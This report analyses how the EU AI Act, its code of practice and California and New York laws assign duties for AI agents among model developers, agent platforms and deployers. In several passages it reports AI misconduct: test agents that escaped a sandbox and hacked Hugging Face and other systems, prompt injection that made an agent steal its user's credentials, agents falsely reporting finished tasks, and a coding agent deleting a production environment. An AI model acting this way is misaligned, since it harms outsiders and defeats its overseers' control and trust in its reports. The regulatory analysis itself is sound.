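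If the platform advertises "one agent for every job in your business" and its video shows a manager shortlisting applicants, the agent is high-risk under the draft and the platform has a provider's duties, even if clause 14 of its terms prohibits recruitment. Arthur Cox notes that a system can be high-risk without anyone using it for a high-risk purpose. Read literally, this would make a retailer the deployer of a high-risk system even if it used the agent only to order candles. The draft's general principles contain no exception for such a retailer, and the final version should probably include one.

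A platform can avoid this outcome by excluding high-risk uses everywhere, as the law firm Paul, Weiss recommends to companies selling agent platforms or access to language models. Platforms will have good reason to take that advice. If most do, the rules on changing a system's purpose, described below, will place more of the high-risk duties on customers who ignore the exclusions.

The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission published it on 19 May 2026 (Duball, *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*) and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software, reports that the Commission promised to adopt a final version by the end of the year, but none had appeared by early December. Even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but regulators are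 likely to use it as their starting point.

### How another company becomes the provider

The company that first sold a system can stop being its provider. Under Article 25(1), as amended in July 2026 and reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, a deployer or another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its intended purpose. The first two conditions apply only if the system is already high-risk. Neither would apply if the retailer renamed the candle agent for use in its own shops or connected it to new stock software.

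As an example of the first event, suppose the platform sells a version of the purchasing agent that also decides which individual customers may pay in instalments. Judging a person's creditworthiness is an Annex III use, so this version is high-risk. If the retailer puts its own brand on it and supplies it to its franchise shops, the retailer becomes the provider, even if it wrote none of the software. Its contract with the platform can allocate the provider's obligations differently, but Article 25(1) contains no such provision for the other two events.

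A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment, which checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Suppose the platform assessed the credit version on the assumption that staff would review every refusal, and the retailer then removes that review. Human oversight is one of the Act's requirements, so the retailer has probably made a substantial modification and become the provider.

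The result would differ if the platform had planned for the change. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, observes that providers have a strategic choice in how broadly they define the initial assessment. This choice matters for limits on agents because deployers need to be able to adjust them. If the platform assessed the agent with instalment limits from €100 to €1,000, the retailer can raise its limit from €200 to €500 without risking becoming a provider. If the platform assessed only €200, the same change might make the retailer a provider. A platform that wants its customers to set sensible limits should therefore state which settings its assessment covers.

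The third event needs no technical change. Suppose the platform sells its agent for purchasing only and consistently excludes other uses. The retailer then connects the agent to its careers mailbox and tells it to rank job applicants. The retailer has changed the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it high-risk. The retailer therefore replaces the platform as the provider of that particular system.

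If the retailer had instead rented the "every job" agent and given it the same instruction, the platform would have remained the provider. Under the draft guidelines, that agent was already high-risk and its intended purpose already included recruitment, so the instruction would have changed neither.

| What the retailer does | Was the system already high-risk? | Who is the provider afterwards? |
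|---|---|---|
| Renames the ordinary purchasing agent for its own shops | No | Agent platform |
| Puts its brand on the credit version | Yes | Retailer, though a contract may allocate the obligations differently |
| Removes human review from the credit version | Yes | Retailer, if the assessment did not allow for it |
| Changes an instalment limit within the assessed range | Yes | Agent platform |
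| Tells the purchasing-only agent to rank job applicants | No | Retailer |
| Tells the "every job" agent to rank job applicants | Yes, under the draft guidelines | Agent platform |

The last two rows show how much can depend on the platform's sales materials. In both cases, the retailer gives the same instruction and knows equally little about how the model might treat different groups of applicants. The platform can test the ranking more competently and at lower cost, because it can test once for all its customers. But if its sales materials carefully exclude this use, the retailer takes on the provider's role. That may be fair if the exclusion actually stops retailers from using the agent in this way. If they ignore it, the company least able to assess the system will be responsible for doing so.

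Many uses will be harder to classify than ranking applicants. Schnurr describes a company that gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. Personnel staff still rank candidates themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some ask it to compare candidates' skills and experience. It is uncertain whether this counts as a change of purpose. A strict reading would turn many ordinary employers into providers of high-risk systems, while a lenient one would let a company hand over most of a hiring decision to the assistant without becoming a provider, as long as a person wrote down the final order.

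### Modifying the model itself

Article 25(1) concerns systems, but a company may also alter the model inside one, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on the company's own data). The Act doesn't specify when this makes the company the provider of a new model, so the Commission addressed the question in guidelines published in July 2025. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, explains that under the guidelines a company becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission expects such a change when the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

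Few deployers will come near the one-third threshold. Suppose the developer trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For a given model, training compute rises roughly in line with the number of tokens, so the retailer would have to train it on about 5 trillion more to reach a third. If all the retailer's past orders and supplier emails came to 100 million tokens, that would be one fifty-thousandth of the amount needed. The retailer can train the model on those records without becoming a model provider.

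The one-third figure is only indicative, so a modification below it could still change the model significantly. Orrick notes that the guidelines leave open whether a series of small modifications counts together, and advises companies to keep a running total. A company that makes a significant change takes on a model provider's obligations, but only for its modification. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too.

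The guidelines do not specify who must keep the model's documentation up to date when a modification falls below the threshold. Orrick infers that the original developer remains responsible, unless the modifier markets the model under its own name. But the Act does not require the modifier to tell the developer what it changed, so the developer would have to get that information by contract.

The compute test is also irrelevant to whether the company has substantially modified a system. The retailer's fine-tuning might use far too little compute to count as creating a new model but still change how the credit version treats older customers. If that change affected the system's compliance in a way the platform had not foreseen, the retailer would become the provider of the system, and the developer would remain the provider of the model.

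A further exception covers a company that does enough training to pass the threshold but uses the resulting model only internally. Schnurr explains that a model provider's duties should not apply in that case, provided that the model carries no systemic risk, does not affect people's rights and is not essential to a product or service for outsiders. The last condition is awkward for a shop that uses the model for restocking, because restocking is an internal process but the shop can't keep selling candles to customers without it.

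### When the duties begin

Duties on providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for Annex III uses and a year later for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus, published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026, postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. A platform that launches a CV-ranking agent in December 2026 therefore has about a year before the high-risk duties apply. These duties cover a system already on the market before the Act's cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly, but few agent platforms are likely to leave a product unchanged for long.

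In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council of the EU blamed the postponement on late technical standards and on delays in setting up national authorities. Providers want the standards because a system that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Commission had proposed tying the new dates to progress on the standards, but legislators chose fixed dates. Paul, Weiss note that the duties will now begin whether or not the standards are ready.

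Guidance on roles is late as well. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reported that the Commission had promised guidelines on responsibilities along the "value chain", which this report calls the chain. Paul, Weiss expected them by September 2026. The Commission also planned guidance on substantial modification. Neither had appeared by early December 2026, so a retailer unsure whether it has become a provider has little to rely on except the wording of the Act.

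### Agents that outgrow their assigned purpose

The rules on modification work best when a system stays the same until somebody deliberately changes it. Schnurr applies them to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer also uses the tool to decide promotions, feeds it attendance records and adds video analysis, the retailer has very probably made a substantial modification. Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's own settings. The vendor might replace the underlying model with a newer one. Companies routinely make such changes, and each can alter who gets an interview.

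Several systems working together create another difficulty. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' surgical risk, and others use the score to advise on anaesthesia and to decide when to raise an alarm after the operation. The first vendor updates its system to make it more accurate for elderly patients, as its original assessment allowed. Nobody has validated the other systems on the new scores, so the alarms may become less reliable. No vendor has made a substantial modification, yet the combined system carries a different risk. Agents that pass work to one another could fail in the same way.

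An agent can also enter a high-risk area without anyone choosing this. Suppose the retailer gives a general agent access to the company's email and tells it to get the shops ready for Christmas. The agent finds that two shops are short of staff, opens the applications in the careers mailbox and sends the manager a ranked list. The platform had excluded recruitment and the retailer never asked for it, so it is hard to say who, if anyone, modified the intended purpose. Schnurr concludes that Article 25(1)(c) is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour, and asks the Commission to explain how responsibility should be divided in such cases.

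Schnurr also recommends practical criteria for substantial modification, with examples of changes that do and don't qualify, and an interpretation that excludes routine updates. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and a lenient threshold would suit companies like them. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification, which would be less convenient for these companies. For agents that change every few weeks, this seems more useful than arguing over each update.

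Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable changes in behaviour cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. The Act allows a high-risk system to keep learning if its provider determined the changes in advance and documented them, which a provider can't do for behaviour it is unable to trace. They advise starting with an inventory of what the agent can do in the outside world, which systems and data it reaches, and whom it affects.

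Gardhouse and colleagues make the broader objection that the Act assumes a system's limits and risks are reasonably stable once it is in use, and that the people behind it have clearly separate roles. Agents make all of these assumptions less reliable. A second paper from the think tank, CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), likewise finds that real chains are often more complex and changeable than the roles the Act prescribes. Fixing roles by intended purpose still makes sense, because a company needs to know its duties before it sells or uses a system. Under a rule based on what an agent turned out to do, the company would learn its duties too late to carry out an assessment. The draft guidelines reduce the risk that general-purpose agents escape the high-risk rules, but they also bring under those rules some agents that only ever do low-stakes tasks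 such as buying candles.

A technical limit on the agent's task would remove some of this uncertainty. If the platform blocks the purchasing agent from the careers mailbox, the agent cannot end up ranking applicants unless the retailer deliberately removes the block. Such barriers carry some weight under the draft guidelines, because the test includes whether a high-risk use is feasible given what the system can do. But most of the test concerns what the provider has written. Schnurr asks whether a provider that forbids high-risk uses should also have to enforce the ban with technical safeguards, which the Act leaves unresolved.

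## Duties on model developers

Under the AI Act, a company's duties for a purchasing agent depend mostly on the agent's purpose. The developer of the underlying model often doesn't know that purpose, because it may supply thousands of agent platforms whose customers use the same model to order candles, rank job applicants and write software. Any duty on the developer therefore has to concern limits that make sense for all these uses.

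### What a developer can and cannot enforce

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can limit agents in four ways. The first is to train the model to refuse certain tasks, or to ask when an instruction is unclear. Every agent built on the model inherits these tendencies. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that some problems are best fixed in training. For example, stopping agents from repeating sensitive training data is more reliable in the model than in each product built on it. But training doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse. It works best against a single request that looks harmful by itself, so a fraudster may get around it by splitting a job into twenty steps that each look like ordinary office work.

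The developer can also restrict access, for example by selling only to vetted customers or releasing a new model to a few of them first. It can monitor the requests that reach its servers, compare them across accounts, and suspend customers. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025. The spies, most likely a Chinese state-sponsored group, used agents built on Claude, so their requests passed through Anthropic, which could cut them off.

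Suspension works less well when the account holder is innocent. In another example, attackers hid instructions on a website, and Google's Antigravity agent followed them and stole its own user's login details and code. Closing that user's account would have stopped the theft but also penalised the victim.

A developer can't enforce a budget it doesn't know about, such as the retailer's €2,500 limit if it is set only on the card. If the retailer writes the limit into its instructions, the developer receives it as text, and a well-trained model will usually follow it. But the developer keeps no running total of the retailer's orders, and to check them it would have to interpret the order format of every platform it supplies. Limits on running time are also hard to enforce. The developer can cap an account's requests, but it can't easily tell whether 4,000 requests in one night come from one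 agent stuck in a loop or from forty shops restocking.

### The AI Act's duties on model providers

The AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The provider must also document the model for companies that build systems on it and for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* sets out how to meet the documentation duties.

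Model developers must give other companies enough information to have a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Gardhouse and colleagues find this duty underspecified, because a developer could report strong results with a few general caveats, and the recipient would have little power to demand more. A warning that the model "may make numerical errors" might satisfy the Act, but it wouldn't prompt a retailer to cap its orders.

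If the model carries systemic risk, Article 55 of the Act also requires the provider to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft, and evaluate it, including by trying to make it misbehave. A systemic risk is one that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market or on society, and can spread through the chain. An unwanted delivery of 400 cartons of candles meets none of these conditions. Even ten thousand such deliveries might not count as a systemic risk, because less advanced models also confuse units with cartons.

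The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* details developers' duties under the EU AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four risks that every signatory must assess: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Gardhouse and colleagues write that complying with the code creates a presumption of conformity with the Act, though the code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of conformity.

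The code applies only to models, but much of it is about what happens when a model becomes an agent. The possible sources of risk include a model's ability to act autonomously, plan over long periods, use tools and evade oversight, as well as a tendency to collude with other AI systems. Signatories must consider the software that others will foreseeably build the model into. New tools or more computing power in use can be a reason to update the model's risk report, even if nobody has retrained the model.

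The code's firmest limit is that a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for error. Otherwise it must hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model until further safeguards make the risks acceptable. However, the signatory sets its own criteria for "acceptable", and the code lists safeguards for agents only as examples. These include ways of identifying agents, special communication protocols and tools that other companies can use to reduce risk. A developer could give platforms a reliable way to halt an agent, but it could instead choose another safeguard from the list.

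Gardhouse and colleagues consider the code fairly comprehensive on testing. They are less confident about its safeguards, which are better suited to stopping single harmful requests than an agent that drifts into bad strategies over a long task.

### California's and New York's laws

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Both acts place their main duties on large developers of the most advanced models, and neither addresses AI agents specifically.

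| | AI Act and its code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, or designated by the European Commission | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Large developers, on similar thresholds |
| Central duty | Assess systemic risks and keep them acceptable | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and follow it | Publish a safety plan, and follow it |
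| Time allowed for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Who receives the report | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | State authorities, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |

A revenue threshold spares small companies and places the heaviest duties on those that can afford to comply. But it also exempts poorly funded laboratories from those duties, even if their models are equally dangerous. The EU threshold does not depend on revenue.

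California law defines a catastrophic risk as one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. For these risks, the law comes close to imposing a duty to set limits, but it lets the developer choose them. The developer writes its own plan and must then follow it, so a company that promises less is harder to catch breaking the law. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied.

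### Expertise against context

One argument for giving developers more duties is that they know how models fail and have the staff and money to test them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that developers also have far more leverage over misuse than deployers, because they decide when to release a new capability and who gets it. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says the leading developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though companies that host and deploy models may deserve a share.

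A developer's repair can also reach every customer. Suppose a developer spends €500,000 training its model not to confuse candles with cartons, and agents built on the model serve 100,000 shops. The repair then costs €5 per shop. The shops could not make it themselves because they have no access to the model's training.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues the opposite in a commentary on a US Senate bill, the FAIRR Act. The bill would have made AI providers liable when people used their tools to break securities law, unless the providers had taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Cato argues that a brokerage can prevent violations more cheaply than the developer of a generic model, because the brokerage has a compliance team and knows what it is trying to do. It extends the argument to private investors, reasoning that legal advice on one known transaction usually costs less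 than a programme to guard against every possible violation.

Cato also expects claimants to pursue the developer because it has money, even when somebody else broke the law. It cites the economist Tyler Cowen's view that AI companies would probably go bankrupt if they were fully liable for everything their models produce. A developer could protect itself by making its models refuse more requests. If it were liable for bad purchases, it might train the model to query any unusually large order. That change would affect every customer, including those with good reason to place large orders. A wedding planner who needs 600 candles by Saturday, for example, would have to find another agent.

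Supporters of developer duties can reasonably reply that a private investor who tells an agent to "grow my savings" doesn't know which trades it will make, so there is no known transaction to take advice on. Most of Cato's objections are also to liability for other people's violations. A developer can estimate the cost of a duty to test its model and watch for obvious abuse, and that duty does not make it pay for every bad trade.

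Opponents can answer that even this duty has side effects. To monitor, developers must examine the confidential business of thousands of companies, and deployers who believe the developer is watching may take less care. These side effects are reasons to keep the duty narrow.

Cato has the stronger argument on spending limits. If developers had to guess how many candles a shop needs, their models would refuse more orders without being safer. Developers can more usefully provide a model that reliably follows the limits in its instructions and be open about when it doesn't. The argument is much weaker for an agent that breaks into another company's computers, because that is harmful whatever the deployer sells, and the developer can test for it before any customer uses the model.

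### When anyone can download the model

All this assumes that the developer still runs the model. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't receive the requests that others send to their own copies, so it can't monitor them, and it has no accounts to suspend. A licence may forbid certain uses, but the developer may never discover a breach. The only safeguard built into the copies is the model's trained behaviour, which users can often remove with further training. A recall, which the code includes among the responses to unacceptable risk, would not reach copies that people have already downloaded.

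The AI Act exempts providers of models under a qualifying free and open-source licence from its documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Copyright duties apply to every provider, and safety and security duties apply to every provider of a model with systemic risk. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) summarised this position, and the final version kept it. To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's parameters and use a licence that meets the Act's conditions.

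The most important duties for the developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk apply before publication. The developer must take its release plans into account when it assesses the risks and chooses safeguards, and must consider whether the safeguards would withstand attempts to remove them through further training. Samwald and colleagues suggest withholding the parameters at first as one possible safeguard. The code's duty to protect the model from theft ends on publication, because the parameters are then public. That duty does not apply to a model less capable than one that is already free to download.

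The developer must continue to update its risk assessment and report serious incidents it learns of. It can still watch public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of how people use the model, and the code includes these among its monitoring methods. Such monitoring may reveal a pattern of misuse, but it won't stop a particular agent.

When a developer releases a model's weights, whoever runs a copy controls how it is used. An agent platform that hosts an open-weight model for its customers sees every request and can suspend any account, as the developer could if it hosted the model itself. Drafters can therefore assign the duties to monitor and suspend to the company operating the model, whether or not that company trained it. If a fraudster runs the model at home, no company can see the requests or cut off access.

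### The July 2026 incident at OpenAI

A developer can also run agents itself, with no customer involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, it had switched off the safeguards that normally stop them from hacking, to measure their full ability, and relied on an isolated test environment to contain them. The agents escaped without being told to and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to the test.

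The argument that developers do not know the context in which their models will be used does not apply here. OpenAI had trained the models, ran them as agents and chose their task, so it was developer, agent platform and deployer at once. It could have set every kind of limit, and it did limit the task and the systems the agents could reach. But the barrier failed, and no alarm led anyone at OpenAI to stop the agents in time.

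The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, alleges that the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The office also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or entered other systems without permission, including foreign government databases of health information, and compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

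On 4 August, a coalition of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about the incident (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). California opened a formal investigation that month and served a subpoena in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). It sued on 16 November, asking a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

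California bases its case on its general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also argues that OpenAI had misled the public about its precautions. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The state's new law on advanced models was of little help, even for finding out what had happened. KQED reports that developers must notify the state only of incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Whether the exclusion applies is arguable, because its wording concerns evaluations designed to make a model deceive its developer. But even without the exclusion, a break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion will usually fall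 outside the law. The EU's code has a much lower threshold for reporting. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved.

Whether European law covers the incident is disputed. The European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Anthropic had disclosed that its own models accessed the systems of three real organisations during testing, according to a headline in Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

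Some lawyers argue that such tests fall outside the AI Act because Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The law firm CMS, in *General-purpose AI models*, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for those purposes before release. On this reading, a developer takes on the Act's duties when it puts the model on the market, regardless of what its agents did during earlier tests.

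The exemption can be challenged in two ways. First, the Act requires providers to deal with systemic risks from developing their models, as well as from their sale and use, and the code's signatories, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, accept duties before release. This is good evidence of what legislators wanted, but a voluntary code can't extend the Act. The second challenge depends on which model did the damage. OpenAI attributed the incident to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one it had not yet released. The exemption is harder to claim for GPT-5.6 Sol, because the code treats a version without safeguards as part of the same model as the version on sale.

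The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside the laboratory, so a regulator would have to argue that an accidental escape counts as such testing. It would be simpler to amend the Act so that the exemption ends once a test affects outsiders' systems.

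Developers should have to contain dangerous tests, but prohibiting the tests would be a mistake. The attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August called on it to stop prompting models to attempt advanced attacks in internal evaluations until it could show that it could do so safely, Fox Business reported. Yet the EU's code requires developers to compare a model's risks with safeguards in place against its risks when testers draw out its full abilities, and a developer can't learn how well a model hacks without letting it try. A developer running hundreds of agents with their safeguards off should have to limit how long they run, and give someone outside the test team the job of watching for escapes and the power to stop every agent at once.

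## Duties on agent platforms and tool suppliers

A model developer can train its model to respect a spending limit, but the agent platform can block any order that exceeds it. The AI Act requires platforms to build such controls only for high-risk systems.

### How a platform carries out an action

Most agents run in a loop, in which the model proposes a step and the platform carries it out. In the candle case, one round goes like this:

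1. The platform sends the model the retailer's instructions, the results so far and a list of tools it may request.
2. The model returns text requesting the ordering tool, with the wholesaler, the item and a quantity of 400.
3. The platform checks the request against the agent's permissions and limits. It can allow the order, refuse it or hold it for a person.
4. If it allows the order, the platform sends it to the wholesaler's system, using login details that the model never needs to see.
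5. The platform records the request and the wholesaler's reply.
6. It passes the reply to the model and starts another round, or it stops the agent.

*A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents* (Hacker and Holweg, 2026) describes the model's part of this loop as probabilistic, so the same stock figures might produce an order for 34 cartons one morning and 400 the next. Tool calls are generally deterministic because they follow a fixed format, so the check in step 3 can be ordinary code. If the cap is €2,500, the code rejects an order for €14,400 every time, whatever justification the model outputs.

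| Bound | Where the platform can enforce it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Step 1, by offering only the tools and data the task needs | The agent misuses a tool it does need |
| Tools and permissions | Step 3, by refusing requests outside the agent's permissions | The agent reaches the same system another way, such as through a web browser |
| Spending | Step 3, by adding each order to a running total | The seller adds delivery charges later, or two agents draw on the same remaining budget at once |
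| Running time | Step 6, by counting rounds, minutes or text processed | A tool goes on working on a request it has already received |
| Stopping | Steps 3 and 6, by holding an action or ending the loop | The wholesaler has already dispatched the goods |

Nannini and colleagues recommend removing an agent's ability to delete files rather than instructing the model not to delete them. An agent that summarises emails only needs to read the inbox, so its connection to the mail server should offer no command for sending or deleting. They also suggest issuing login details for one action at a time, which would stop an agent with access to an order from using that access to change the delivery address as well.

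A platform can hold one order without stopping all the agent's work. In a design that Nannini and colleagues describe, the platform works out which later actions depend on the held order and lets the rest continue. While the manager considers the candles, the agent can still order soap. If holds froze all the shop's purchasing every morning, the manager would probably switch the approvals off.

### Moving oversight to the orchestration layer

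What looks like one agent often consists of several. One might read the stock database, another compare wholesalers and a third place orders. The software that coordinates them, called the orchestration layer, divides up the work, passes information between them, pauses for human approval and restarts an agent stuck in a loop. Hacker and Holweg argue that oversight should shift towards this layer. They say testing the model alone is not enough, because an agent's risks depend on the systems it can reach, the agents it works with and the setting in which someone uses it.

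A Chinese criminal case gives this some support. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reports that a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chat application, of producing obscene material. The court held them at fault because it found that their own components, not the underlying model, had elicited the material. AlienChat only produced conversation, whereas an agent platform can also give a model access to a company's money.

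Hacker and Holweg also consider special duties for what they call base agents, which are general-purpose agents that many other companies build into their products. These duties would resemble the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. They give four arguments in favour:

- One company could deal with a shared risk once, instead of every customer repeating the work.
- The software around a model can add risks that the model does not have on its own.
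- The underlying model may be too small to attract the Act's heavier duties, even if the finished agent is dangerous.
- Some uses with large consequences are not high-risk under the Act. Their example is a coding agent that writes, tests and installs security updates on laptops worldwide.

But they argue that most of the risk originates in the model, whose developer already has duties, and that another layer of rules would burden the many small firms that build agents. Other laws also cover part of the problem. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will impose security requirements on manufacturers of digital products from 11 December 2027. They conclude that there is "no major urgency" for reform. Although they want oversight to move to the layer that platforms run, their proposals for the AI Act mainly concern deployers and model developers. These proposals would set a compulsory schedule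 of human review for agents in high-risk uses and require model developers to help deployers who become providers.

This conclusion is more convincing for security than for spending. A cybersecurity law would not require a cap on an order for 400 cartons, because the order involves no security breach, and the model developer's duties do not cover it either. The claim that risk originates in the model is also doubtful for permissions, since the same model can do far more damage with a company card than with read-only access to the stock list. A duty on platforms to enforce spending caps would address this difference and be much lighter than a new regime for base agents.

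### What the AI Act requires of high-risk platforms

From December 2027, a platform that markets an agent with a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, must meet the Act's requirements for providers. According to Hacker and Holweg, giving a model tools and coordinating its work does not ordinarily make the platform a provider of the model as well.

They argue that a general-purpose agent is high-risk only if its provider specifically intends a high-risk use, which conflicts with the position the European Commission took a month later. Otherwise, they say, the rule that makes a customer the provider when it puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use would be pointless. But the rule would still apply to customers of platforms that had clearly excluded those uses, so this argument does not settle the question. Nannini and colleagues suggest that, until it is settled, platforms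 that do not exclude high-risk uses should design for the strictest category of use they can foresee.

Four of the requirements directly concern limits. Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse. For example, a busy manager might let a CV-ranking agent send rejections that nobody has read. The platform could hold each rejection until a person has opened the application. The Act does not prescribe this limit, so whether it exists depends on how well the platform assesses the risk.

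Article 12 requires the system to keep automatic records. AAIF, the Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes open standards for agents, says that a useful record shows what the agent requested, what happened, and which versions of the model and policy were active. The agent's own account is not enough, because in a study that Nannini and colleagues cite, agents reported completing tasks when the state of the underlying systems showed otherwise. Hacker and Holweg worry that recording every step would use enormous storage and energy. A platform could avoid most of this use by recording tool requests and results but not the model's intermediate reasoning.

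Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, monitor it and intervene. People do not have to approve every action. Nannini and colleagues read the article as making the form of oversight depend on the risks the provider has identified. Reviewing a sample of rankings afterwards might be enough, but a rejection email may need approval first because nobody can unsend it. They also want the controls to sit outside the model, since training can reward a model for evading oversight and an instruction may not undo that habit. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a discussion forum hosted by the Commission, argues that oversight must cover individual actions while the agent is running, because a sequence of harmless-looking actions can cause a loss. A platform would therefore have to check running totals as well as individual actions.

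Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues take this to mean that an agent must not be able to do anything its user could not. For example, a junior employee's agent should be unable to open the salary records. *The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025. Withholding permission to delete would have prevented this more reliably than improving the agent's code. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's performance measures poorly suited to agents, although robustness comes closest to what matters.

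### What platforms publish about safety

Platforms can build these controls without a legal duty, but their customers have little information about whether they do. Staufer and colleagues searched public documents for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries. The share of empty entries was 66% for the 13 business platforms, 60% for the 5 browser agents and 44% for the 12 chat products.

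The developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclosed no internal safety test results, and there was no information about outside testing for 23 of the agents. Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a safety report on the agent itself, and all four come from companies that train their own models. Seven of the 13 business platforms described guardrails that customers could set up, but no way to isolate the agent from other systems.

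An empty entry does not prove that a control is missing, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies made substantive comments. The index also favours large and popular products and is almost a year old. Even so, a regulator relying on voluntary disclosure at the time would have had little evidence that a platform's spending cap worked.

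### When the deployer runs the software itself

The operator of a hosted platform still controls the software after selling access to it. If the operator discovers that agents are confusing candles with cartons, it can add a check for every customer the same day. The developer of a free framework publishes code that others copy, but cannot see what the copies do. A retailer running a copy on its own server controls the whole agent loop and can remove any of the developer's checks.

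A framework supplied without a model may not be an AI system. Sun and colleagues define a system as a model plus other components, including an interface. On that definition, the framework becomes part of a system only when the retailer connects a model to it. The AI Act also exempts complete systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to the transparency rules.

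The duty to operate the controls should therefore fall on whoever runs the loop. A framework's author could have a smaller duty to supply a working spending cap, a way to stop a single agent and cautious default settings. Of the seven agents in the index that have a public framework, two, Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n, had no documented way to stop them. The retailer could switch off its server, but it might then not know which orders had gone through. Volunteers might stop publishing useful code if they faced penalties, so it would be sensible to limit this smaller duty to companies that supply frameworks commercially.

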